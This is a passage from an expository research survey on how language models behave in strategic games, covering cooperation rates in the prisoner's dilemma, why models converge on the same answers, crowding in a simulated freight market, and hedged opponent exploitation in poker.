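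The summaries changed some preferences considerably. DeepSeek V3.2 spent 27.4 per cent of its time on diplomacy with the ordinary report and 46.7 per cent with the summaries. A model's preferred route therefore depends partly on how the harness presents the game. The way models switched between routes was more stable. Chen and colleagues found that these switching patterns had an average correlation of 0.76 between the two versions of the same model, against 0.07 between different models.

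As in poker, models with different approaches could be about equally strong. Sonnet 4.5 with the ordinary report had an Elo rating of 1497, and MiniMax M2.5 with the summaries had 1491. Neither differed significantly from the built-in AI, whose rating was fixed at 1500. Only one of the eight players can win, but two can help each other at the expense of the other six, so these games include cooperation as well as conflict.

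### Styles of cooperation

The idea that each model has its own "strategic fingerprint" comes from 2025 research on the prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they earn 3 points each, and if both defect, they earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does, but two players who keep cooperating earn more than two who keep defecting.

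Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in tournaments against ten hand-written strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. After each round-robin, successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. Each round had a fixed chance of being the last (10, 25 or 75 per cent, depending on the tournament), so the length of a match was unpredictable.

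Payne and Alloui-Cros tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini from OpenAI and Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash from Google, and added Claude 3 Haiku in the final tournament. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, the Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, even when this hurt them badly, and Claude was the quickest to restore cooperation after a defection. The researchers ran each tournament only once, so chance may have affected which strategies survived, but the findings about the models' habits are better established because they draw on thousands of decisions.

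Affonso tested two of the same models and also found GPT-4o Mini more cooperative than Gemini 2.5 Flash. In later versions, the order reversed. The table gives Affonso's cooperation rates, in per cent, for three generations each of OpenAI's Mini models and Google's Flash models. All six models faced the same range of opponents, including one another.

| Model | Average | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
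|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5 | 62.9 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 |

In 2025, Google's models could reasonably be described as ruthless and OpenAI's as trusting, but neither description fitted a year later. Affonso reports a 33-fold decline in cooperation for OpenAI, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller type of model. Comparing Mini models gives an eightfold decline. Not every newer model follows these trends. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, and Google's rate fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

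Knowing which company made a model is thus of limited use even for predicting how much it cooperates. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent among OpenAI's eight models and from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's six. Anthropic's models looked more consistent, with four larger models between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent and two versions of the smaller Haiku 4.5 at about 39 per cent.

Part of that gap within Anthropic's range comes from the opponents. The larger Claude models faced only hand-written strategies, while Haiku also faced other language models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. Its opponents had cooperated in about 72 per cent of the rounds it was responding to, compared with about half for Haiku's. If Opus had responded the same way to opponents that cooperated as often as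 Haiku's, its cooperation rate in those rounds would have fallen from about 68 to about 49 per cent. This calculation may overcorrect, since some of the opponents' cooperation was a response to Opus's own. Differences in opponents don't explain the gap between Opus and GPT-5 Nano, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated.

Average cooperation rates also don't show when a model cooperates. The players in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas knew that each game lasted ten rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so a player who cares only about points should defect there. Expecting this, such a player has no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Claude Opus 4.6 nonetheless cooperated in 56.9 per cent of final rounds across all the ten-round cooperation games. Gemini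 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 per cent of ninth rounds and never in the tenth. GPT-4.1's rate similarly fell from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, so the last-round drop is not particular to one company's models. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may not have reasoned backwards from the last round.

Even models from the same family can behave in opposite ways. Mammadli and colleagues tested the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. A driver who keeps going wins if the other swerves, but both crash if neither does. Granite 4.1 8B kept going in 96 per cent of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions always swerved. In Affonso's versions of chicken, by contrast, 20 of the 25 models behaved alike and almost never took the risky option.

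### One model compared with many people

The fingerprints describe differences between models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a single model varies from one game to the next, compared with people. It uses a mixed-motive game in which two companies race to develop AI. In every round, each company chooses safe or unsafe development. The unsafe choice moves it forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and brings a larger immediate reward. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end wins 100 points.

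The winner may lose everything if it chose unsafe development in any round. The probability is the share of rounds in which it did so, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version. If the maximum is 60 per cent and half its choices were unsafe, the winner has a 30 per cent chance of ending with nothing. The loser always keeps its small earnings from each round.

Pham and colleagues compared 340 human players with 420 model players, 60 for each of seven models. The models were Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, and Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google. For the first five rounds, the researchers recorded what each player did, what the opponent did and who was ahead. A clustering program then grouped similar sequences without using information about who had produced them. It found eleven types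 of play and left 98 of the 760 sequences unassigned.

All eleven types occurred among humans. Claude Opus 5 used only two of them, and 93 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's sequences fell into two. For GPT-5-nano, 95 per cent fell into three. In contrast, 52 per cent of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted no type. It chose unsafe development 54 per cent of the time in those rounds, close to the human average of 56 per cent, but its sequences were distributed quite differently, so a model that matches the human average may not match the range of human play.

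The models were narrow in different ways. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 17 per cent of rounds and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 83 per cent. Pham and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify which of eight groups (seven models and the humans) had produced a sequence. It was right in 38.9 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. It correctly identified 96.7 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's sequences but only 33.2 per cent of the human sequences, which overlapped with those of several models.

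Several features of the comparison make it easier for the humans to show more types of play. A type counts as present among them even if only one of 340 people used it, while each model had only 60 chances to show it. Each model also played against itself, so its 60 sequences came from 30 races, and the opponent's moves, which the program included in its clustering, came from the same model. The 60 runs of a model are also more like one person playing 60 times than 60 different people playing once.

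The models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37.0 per cent of the time. They did not test the seven models in the comparison, which may well be better at this. A model that cannot work out the state of the race could still play in a consistent style. To find out whether one model is less varied than one person, researchers would have to ask individual people to play the race many times.

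## Why models choose the same options, even when paid to differ

Models sometimes agree because they have found the same good moves, as the strongest models did in the generated card games. Competition can also make results more alike, as in the Core War experiments of *Digital Red Queen*. Neither explains why models agree on a question with no best answer. "Name any city in the world" has thousands of acceptable answers, so two players should find it easy to avoid each other's answer, but language models are much worse at it than people are.

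Models may choose the same options for four main reasons. They learn from much the same text, fine-tuning often shows them one right answer where several exist, writing out their reasoning may strengthen a slight preference, and they are poor at choosing at random.

### Picking, matching and differing

In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 models and 301 people in the United States twelve open-ended requests, such as naming a city, a colour or a month. In one version, players only had to give a valid answer. In a second, they earned a reward for giving the same answer as another player, and in a third, for giving a different one. People played for a dollar, while the models only had a prompt that mentioned a reward. Each model answered every request 50 times per version in separate conversations, so the researchers could compare its answers with those of its own copies.

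The table shows how often two players gave the same answer, in per cent.

| Players | Any valid answer | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two different models | 36 | 52 | 8 |

Ballestero and colleagues call similarity without incentives "primary monoculture" and the adjustment to incentives "strategic monoculture", and models show both. When asked for any positive number, models chose 1 only 5.8 per cent of the time, but when rewarded for matching they chose it 78.8 per cent of the time, presumably because it is the number another player is most likely to think of. When rewarded for differing, they made more varied choices, but not nearly varied enough. Pairs of models that agreed more without an incentive also tended to agree more when rewarded for differing.

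The comparison with simple picking is flawed because the prompts that offered a reward also told the models to think thoroughly, and the picking prompt didn't. When the researchers added that instruction to the picking prompt, agreement between copies fell from 57 to 45 per cent among the 14 models still available. The table therefore understates how strongly the models respond to a reward for matching and overstates how strongly they respond to a reward for differing.

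The models also varied widely around these averages. Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed with its copies 92 or 93 per cent of the time in all three versions, so the incentives had almost no effect on it. DeepSeek-R1's agreement with its copies fell from 65 to 11 per cent when differing was rewarded, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 61 to 12 per cent. Even these two models agreed with their copies more often than pairs of people agreed with each other.

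The models could readily list many valid answers to each request, and most of them understood the task. When they were rewarded for differing, the most common plan in their written reasoning was to choose something obscure. But this doesn't help much against a copy, because two copies that search for an unlikely city in the same way tend to find the same one.

### Shared training text

Agreement between different models is the best evidence that shared training text leads them to choose the same options. Copies of one model are alike in every respect, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that the text is the cause. When asked simply to pick an answer, two different models gave the same one 36 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for two people. When asked for a professional athlete, the models named LeBron James in 68 per cent of answers, while the most common human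 answer, Michael Jordan, made up 25 per cent of human answers.

Besides sharing text, different models are trained with similar methods, and three of the 16 models in this experiment were Llama or Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further. Nobody has trained otherwise identical models on separate bodies of text and compared their choices, so it is unknown how much the text itself contributes.

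Recognising a game from the training text also doesn't determine how a model plays it. Foster read 20 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's replies in a version of matching pennies from a 2001 experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. In two of those replies, the model named the experiment but chose opposite moves. Affonso also found large differences in how readily models cooperate, despite their shared training text.

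Training text may better explain which answer a model gives first than why it repeats that answer so often. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied models that stand in for survey respondents. Models tuned to follow instructions collapsed to a single answer instead of reproducing the spread of human answers. They did worse than their purely pretrained versions in every family the researchers could compare, and the gap grew with each later stage of training. More pretraining on ordinary text did not change that gap. This suggests that much of the narrowing comes from what developers do after pretraining.

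The models retain information about other answers. Jang and colleagues found that the same models could accurately describe the spread of human answers when asked for it in a single reply.

### Fine-tuning on one right answer

If several replies to a prompt are equally good but the fine-tuning data includes only one, the model learns to prefer that one and avoid the others.

Sha and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on four games: ordinary tic-tac-toe, and games played on a board of 15 cells, on the twelve corners of two joined cubes, and on a five-by-five grid where four marks forming a square win. They collected positions from random play and used a solver to list the best moves in each. In the five-by-five game, the solver looked only four moves ahead, so its lists were a strong guide but were not proven correct.

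The researchers built two kinds of training set from the same positions. The first always gave the first best move on the solver's list, and the second gave every best move. A position with three best moves appeared three times in each set, with the same answer every time in the first and a different answer each time in the second. Because the sets matched in size and positions, any difference between the trained models would come from the answers. The researchers made each kind of set with and without written reasoning.

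They then tested the models on 200 positions per game, half from the training set and half new. They left out positions in which every legal move was best, since a model can't make a mistake there.

Training on one move per position made the models more accurate but much less varied, and with reasoning their action entropy was close to zero. Training on every best move restored some variety. With reasoning, these models were about as accurate on the training positions as those trained on single moves, and more varied in all four games. Without reasoning, training on every best move often left the model less accurate.

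Most of the variety disappeared in the first few passes through the training data, while accuracy was still low. This suggests that improving accuracy did not cause the loss of variety, since the two should then have changed together.

Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 widened the range of games that the original model played, but it had only about an eighth as much effect on the model trained on single moves. A small effect is expected when a model strongly favours one move. For example, a model that gives a move a probability of 99.9 per cent at temperature 1 still gives it about 97 per cent at temperature 2.

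In the single-move set, the answer was always whichever of the best moves came first on the list. The model could therefore learn a fixed rule for breaking ties as well as a move for each position. If many people had written the examples, they would probably have broken ties in different ways, which would have narrowed the model's choices less.

Qwen3-8B is also a small model, and these games are very simple, so the claim that the same process narrows the play of frontier models is an inference. Frontier models are trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which this experiment did not test. Jang and colleagues' survey results make the inference more plausible, because they found narrowing after instruction tuning in several model families.

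### Reasoning and slight preferences

In these games, reasoning lowered entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, often without making the model more accurate. Sha and colleagues suggest that reasoning strengthens a weak preference the model already has. Suppose a model leans 55 to 45 towards one of two equally good moves. It is slightly more likely to discuss that move first, and once it has written a point in the move's favour, the next sentence is more likely to support it too. By the end, the reasoning favours one move, and the model chooses it. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the researchers did not measure how the preference changed during reasoning.

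A prompt that improves a model's play can also make that play less varied. Sha and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the instructions they gave Qwen3-8B. Against a simple opponent program, the model played 96 different games out of 200 with the original prompt, but only 6 with the improved one. The improved prompt raised the model's rating, but the model was still weaker than a program that takes an immediate win, blocks an immediate loss and plans no further.

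Foster's newer and larger models show a similar effect. When the instructions gave two options unequal probabilities, Nemotron 3.5, an open model, should have chosen the less likely option about 666 times out of 3,840. It did so 1,450 times without reasoning and only 46 times with it, so reasoning turned too much variation into almost none. The commercial models always reasoned in these tests, so the comparison covers only the three open ones.

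In every matching pennies reply that Foster read from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the correct mixture and then argued for a single choice. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

Reasoning sometimes reduces agreement between copies of a model. In one role in matching pennies, it reduced agreement between copies of Gemma 4 from 83 to 73 per cent. In some replies the model chose the option with the larger equilibrium probability, and in others the option with higher combined earnings. Telling models to think thoroughly also reduced agreement when they were just naming cities and colours. Reasoning seems to narrow choices most when one argument clearly stands out, but copies may settle on different arguments when several are equally available.

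### Failing to choose at random

Poor randomisation matters most when copies of a model face the same question. Ballestero and colleagues point out that two copies with the same prompt and no randomness always agree. They then earn the maximum when matching pays and nothing when differing pays. A player who chooses uniformly at random among *n* options differs from the opponent with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, whatever the opponent does. When the options are the twelve months, that is about 92 per cent.

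To find out how much of the problem came from difficulty randomising, the researchers asked each model to list 100 valid answers, or as many as existed, and then choose one at random. Two copies that both did this agreed 12 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the same models under the ordinary instruction to differ, so the models could do better than they had. But they still didn't choose uniformly, which would have produced agreement of only about 2 per cent, allowing for the small number of months and letters.

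When one copy used the list and the other followed the ordinary instruction, agreement fell to 4 per cent, the same rate as between two people. Two copies need less randomness to avoid matching if they approach the question differently.

Ballestero and colleagues ran ten of the models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. The highest temperature reduced agreement in all three versions of the task, which helped a little when the task rewarded differing and hurt when it rewarded matching. Even at the highest temperature, copies of a model agreed more than people did when the task rewarded differing. Giving the models personas based on the human participants also made copies' choices less alike, but people were still better at differing.

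Showing a model its earlier choices creates another problem, because the model tends to alternate between options instead of choosing randomly. Foster had each model make ten choices in a row and told it to pick each of two options half the time. Five of the six models got close to an even split, but they did so by switching options in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, whereas a fair coin gives five heads in ten tosses only about a quarter of the time.

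Giving a model a source of random numbers removes most of its difficulty in carrying out a stated mixture. With this tool, the average gap between stated and actual frequencies fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less for all six models. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) gets a similar benefit without an outside tool by having the model write a random-looking string and derive its choice from that string. This helped a model compete with a strong opponent at rock-paper-scissors.

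The model must also decide when to randomise. In matching pennies, Gemma 4 used the random-number tool in 98 per cent of decisions when the prizes were equal, but in only 7 per cent when they were unequal. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that stronger models randomised more when the prompt told them that uniform random play was the equilibrium.

### When the other player wants to match

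In Ballestero and colleagues' task, both players gain by differing, whereas in matching pennies one player gains by differing and the other by matching. A player that can't avoid giving the same answer as a partner who also wants to differ is likely to have more trouble with an opponent who is trying to predict its choice.

The agreement rate sets a minimum for how well such an opponent can do. If a model gives its answers with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, two copies agree with probability *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …. An opponent who knows these probabilities and always guesses the most likely answer is right with the largest of them, which is never smaller than that sum. Agreement averaged 27 per cent when differing paid, so an informed opponent's best guess would have been right between 27 and about 52 per cent of the time on average. An opponent who doesn't know the probabilities can still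 reach 27 per cent by running a copy of the model with the same prompt and playing its answer.

Foster measured how much players lose by being predictable in matching pennies with unequal prizes. If both players choose Top, the matcher's prize is 2, 4 or 8 times a base amount, depending on the version. In equilibrium, the matcher chooses Top half the time in every version, because that leaves the other player with no better option. But all six models chose Top at least 95 per cent of the time when the prize was 8 times the base amount. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96 per cent of people also chose Top in that version, which suggests that the mistake is not unique to language models.

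For each prompt, Foster used half of a model's replies to find the opponent's best fixed choice and tested that choice on the other half. When the models had no random-number tool, the opponent earned 16 per cent more than its equilibrium payoff against Gemini 3.8 Flash, 56 per cent more against Nemotron 3.5, and between 21 and 26 per cent more against the other four models. When the models had the tool, the opponent made no detectable gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, but still gained between 4 and 14 per cent against the other four.

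These figures assume an opponent who has already seen replies to the same prompt, but only five from each commercial model and 20 from each open one. Foster did not test whether an opponent could learn a model's habits during a match. But if many people use the same model, an opponent can study one copy and use what it learns against the rest.

The comparison between the two kinds of game has other limits. Two players who both want to differ can do so without any randomness, for example if one always names Paris and the other always names Lima. A fixed choice gives no protection against an adversary, who can learn it. Low agreement between people therefore shows that they differ from one another, but it is weak evidence about whether any one of them is hard to predict. Predictability also hurts a player much less in some adversarial games, such as the generated card games, than in others.

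### Expecting the other player to choose alike

Similarity can help players who share interests, provided they take it into account. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player more whichever choice the other player makes. But two players who are sure to make the same choice can only both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation.

The argument also works when similarity is only partial. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets nothing. If a player expects the other to make the same choice with probability *b* and otherwise to defect, cooperating yields 2*b* points on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better when *b* is above one half. Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because a player's own choice is evidence about what the other will do, but causal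 decision theorists reject it because the choice does not cause the other player to do anything.

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. Their apparent favouritism towards their own kind therefore depended on expecting similar choices, not on identity.

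In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models different similarity scores, from 0 to 100 per cent, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at zero, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent, in seven of ten runs, and less often at higher scores. GPT-4o's choices were mixed throughout.

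In their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed their own earnings and rarely the welfare of both players. They also mentioned shared reasoning more often as the score rose, which fits the calculation above better than it fits simple kindness.

But the models did not reliably ignore meaningless similarity scores. In some runs, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, though not always when the score was 100 per cent. A false claim of similarity could therefore lead some models to cooperate with an opponent who intends to defect.

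Knowing that they are similar helps players much less when they need to differ. In one test, Ballestero and colleagues told models that the other player was an identical copy. When differing was rewarded, agreement fell by only 2 percentage points. A model that expects a copy to reason as it does can conclude that both should cooperate, and both can act on that conclusion. But the same expectation gives neither copy a reason to name one city over another, so they still need randomness or some difference between them to choose differently.

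### What crowding costs

Ballestero and colleagues use a hiring example to illustrate how making the same choice can do harm. Half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms together can hire half of all applicants. Each firm uses an AI agent to score applicants from either their CVs or their letters. An applicant's score is 1 if they are highly productive and 0 otherwise, plus a random error. CVs and letters are equally informative, and their errors are independent.

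If both agents read CVs, their scores for each applicant are identical. The firms hire everyone who scores above 0.5, and 69 per cent of these hires are productive. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, each applicant has two separate chances to score well. More people would then clear the old threshold than there are jobs, so both firms can raise it to about 1.05. The share of their hires who are productive rises to 73 per cent, although neither agent is more accurate.

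The example is a calculation, not a measurement of real firms, and it assumes that two agents reading the same document make exactly the same errors. The loss would be smaller for models whose errors only partly overlap.

Unlike a one-off choice, a market can also respond to crowding. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 shippers, run by GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. Each shipper ranked three carriers, and the load went to the first with enough room. Carriers that turned loads away raised their prices.

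In one simulated market, between 19 and 38 of the 50 shippers chose the same carrier on the first day, whichever company's model they used. Ezaki and colleagues had generated the carriers at random, so no model could have read about them in training. The most popular carrier was the cheapest of the highly reliable established ones, and the models seem to have weighed the same information in much the same way. The choice was sensible for a single shipper but became a poor one because so many others made it.

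The crowding then eased. In the main runs, the three most popular carriers received 79 per cent of first choices on the first day. By the end of the month, their share of a running record weighted towards recent choices was 42 per cent, compared with 18 per cent when shippers chose at random. In one run, the original favourite's price reached the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 per cent.

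Most of this adjustment happened because capacity limits forced shippers to use other carriers. When prices responded only a fifth as fast, the crowding lasted longer, but the favourite's final share was similar. The adjustment raised shippers' average price from 0.53 to 0.96 on the simulation's scale. It was also incomplete in some markets. Across ten runs, the final share of the top three carriers ranged from roughly a third to two-thirds.

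Mixing the three companies' models had no clear effect. The final share of the top three averaged 41 per cent with the mixture and 46 per cent with GPT alone, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. All three models began with the same favourite, so a large benefit would have been surprising.

Showing how much room each carrier had left worked much better. It cut the final share of the top three to 29 per cent and doubled the shippers' average gain from a load. The figures changed during the day as carriers filled up, so a shipper choosing in the afternoon saw different information from one choosing in the morning. Agents with the same preferences could therefore make different choices without randomness.

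## When an underused option pays

An option's payoff depends on what everyone else does, as the crowding in Ezaki and colleagues' freight market illustrates. When players are paired at random, an option's value is its average payoff against the field, with each opposing strategy weighted by how often a player meets it. If the field uses strategy *j* with frequency *f*ⱼ, and option *i* earns *u*(*i*, *j*) against it, the value of *i* is the sum of *f*ⱼ × *u*(*i*, *j*) over every *j*.

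In this sum, an option doesn't score higher just because it is rare. An option's popularity affects the players who choose it only when they meet each other. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded models for naming different cities, models lost only by naming the same city, so the rarest answer was the best one. In a zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, players who choose the same option tie, so neither gains or loses.

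Suppose three options form a cycle: B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The field plays A 70 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 10 per cent. A newcomer who plays B beats 70 per cent of the field and loses to 10 per cent, for an average of +0.6. A averages 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. C, the rarest option, does worst, with an average of 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5.

Comparing the field with the equilibrium would also mislead the newcomer into treating C as the underused option, because equilibrium play uses each option a third of the time and C falls further short of that share than B does. B is the underused option here because it beats what most of the field plays.

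An option's value depends on the mix of opponents a player actually meets, and that mix can change during a tournament. If the same field plays a large knockout in which a coin toss settles ties, B players survive more often than A players, and by the fourth round the field is about 24 per cent A, 72 per cent B and 4 per cent C. B was the best choice in the first three rounds, but in the fourth it earns only 0.21 on average, while C earns 0.48.

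### How copying uses up an advantage

Suppose other players notice B's results, and a share *x* of the field switches from A to B. B now earns 0.6 − *x*, because each switch leaves one fewer opponent for B to beat. C earns −0.5 + 2*x*, because each switch replaces an opponent who beats C with one who loses to it. The two are equal when *x* is about 0.37, and above that C, originally the worst option, is the best response. B's payoff stays positive until *x* reaches 0.6, so a player who only checks whether it is winning will be late to notice that C has become better.

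Early adopters earn more when others copy them slowly. If a tenth of the field switches to B after each contest, B earns 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in the first four, and C is the better choice in the fifth. If a hundredth switches after each contest, B stays the best choice for 37 contests.

An advantage fades differently if the new option has no counter. Suppose an option D beats A, B and C. It scores 1 point a round at first and 1 − *x* when a share *x* of the field has adopted it. Its score falls to zero as everyone adopts it, but D remains the best choice throughout, so the field settles on it. Switching to D makes a player stronger, unlike switching from A to B, which only changes which opponents can beat them.

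### The price of exploiting

A newcomer who always plays B loses a point a round to anyone who always answers with C. It can hedge by playing B with weight *w* and the equilibrium mixture of equal thirds the rest of the time. The mixture averages zero against any opponent, so the hedged strategy gains an average of 0.6*w* a round against this field and loses an average of *w* to a player who always answers with C. If such a player turns up in a fraction *q* of rounds, the newcomer comes out ahead only when *q* is below 0.375. Lowering *w* shrinks the gains and losses in proportion, so it doesn't change this threshold.

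The player can hedge better by taking B's extra probability entirely from C. The simple mixture takes it equally from A and C, but A nearly breaks even against this field while C does badly. Playing A a third of the time, B two-thirds and C never earns about 0.37 and loses at most a third of a point on average against any opponent. The simple mixture with the same risk earns only 0.2. Playing B every time instead raises the profit to 0.6 but triples the exploitability.

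*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced a way to find such hedges in much larger games. The player models its opponent, then finds an equilibrium of an altered game in which the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays as well as it can against the player. The player's strategy in that equilibrium is called a restricted Nash response. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the altered game as starting with a weighted coin flip whose result only the opponent sees.

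When *p* is 0, the response is ordinary equilibrium play, and when *p* is 1, it is a best response to the model. With the 70–20–10 field as the model, the response is equal thirds until *p* reaches about 0.48, because the free part of the opponent's play can still offset the imbalance in the modeled part. When *p* is between about 0.48 and 0.74, the response is the mixture of A and B described above, and at higher values it is always B.

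McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, had already proposed limiting a player to strategies whose worst-case loss stays within a chosen amount. Finding the most profitable of these was too slow for all but very small games. Johanson and colleagues proved that, for any restricted Nash response with *p* above zero, no strategy that is equally or less exploitable earns more against the model.

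### Hedged and unhedged responses in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They modelled seven poker programs, typically from five million hands each, and computed an approximate best response to each model. Then they played each response against all seven programs and an eighth that played close to equilibrium. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750.

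Each best response beat its target and did badly against most other programs. The response to A60, a very weak program, won 2,170 from A60 but lost between 305 and 701 to every other opponent. The responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, although the near-equilibrium program beat A60 by 93. A strategy built to exploit one opponent's mistakes can therefore lose to a much weaker player that makes different mistakes.

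The researchers then computed restricted Nash responses with an exploitability of about 100. The restricted response to A60 won 582 against it, far less than the full best response won but six times as much as near-equilibrium play. Across all eight opponents, the seven restricted responses averaged between 43 and 78. The full best responses averaged between −148 and 3, and the near-equilibrium program averaged 56.

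Those averages include each response's intended target. Against the other opponents, all seven restricted responses earned between 2 and 47 less than the near-equilibrium program did. Hedging greatly reduced the losses that came with exploitation, but a player still earned less by targeting the wrong opponent.

The choice of hedge can matter far more in poker than in the three-option game. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) compared two hedges in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The simpler hedge played a full best response to its model of the opponent in half the hands and equilibrium in the rest, while the other was a restricted response with *p* set to 0.5. Their average gains were similar, at 0.227 and 0.193 chips a hand. But the simple hedge's most exploitable strategy could have lost 2.04 chips a hand, compared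 with 0.143 for the restricted response.

The gap is so large because a best response to a nearly correct player is extreme. When two actions earn almost the same against the modelled opponent, the best response always takes the slightly better one, even if a different opponent could then exploit it heavily. A restricted response has to take that other opponent into account. Against one program that called too often, a restricted response earned 46 per cent of the best response's gain with 6 per cent of its exploitability, although that calculation used a perfect model of the program.

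### Safe exploitation

A stricter aim is to exploit opponents without risking a lower expected total than equilibrium play guarantees. Tuomas Sandholm and Sam Ganzfried conjectured that this was impossible, then disproved the conjecture in 2015, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. Their solution depends on what they call gifts, which an opponent gives by playing a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy. Such an opponent loses something even to a player who isn't looking for mistakes. The player keeps a running balance of these gifts and departs from equilibrium only when the most it could lose is no larger than the balance.

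By this definition, the A–B–C cycle contains no gifts. Every option earns zero against equal thirds, so the balance stays at zero however lopsided the field is, and the player can never use B more often. Suppose the game had another option, E, that lost to the other three. An opponent who plays E against equal thirds gives away a point, which the player can risk by choosing B in the next round. The balance returns to zero if the opponent then plays C, but it grows if the opponent plays A, and the player can continue. Folding an unbeatable hand in poker is a similar gift.

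Even without gifts, a player willing to lose one point on average over a whole match can start with a balance of 1 and risk part of it on B. Against the 70–20–10 field the balance tends to grow, and the player's expected loss cannot exceed one point, however long the match. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines equilibrium play with a learning algorithm and proves that a player can exploit weak strategies in repeated zero-sum games with essentially no expected risk.

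The original method also requires an exact equilibrium, which nobody has for large games such as no-limit poker. Jeary and Turrini instead use the worst-case result of the player's starting strategy as the baseline. The player can then exploit its opponent without falling below that result, although the guarantee is weak if the starting strategy is poor. Jeary and Turrini suggest that this approach could extend to games with more than two players, where equilibrium play guarantees nothing.

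Language models playing in text have no comparable protection. Game Arena's poker prompt encourages them to exploit their opponents' habits, but it doesn't calculate or limit how much they could lose by departing from equilibrium.

### AlphaExploitem

Equilibrium programs usually ignore earlier hands, even in a session of hundreds. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent to use what its opponent did in earlier hands. The agent is a specialised neural network, not a language model. One part processes the current cards and bets, and another processes the full record of previous hands against the same opponent.

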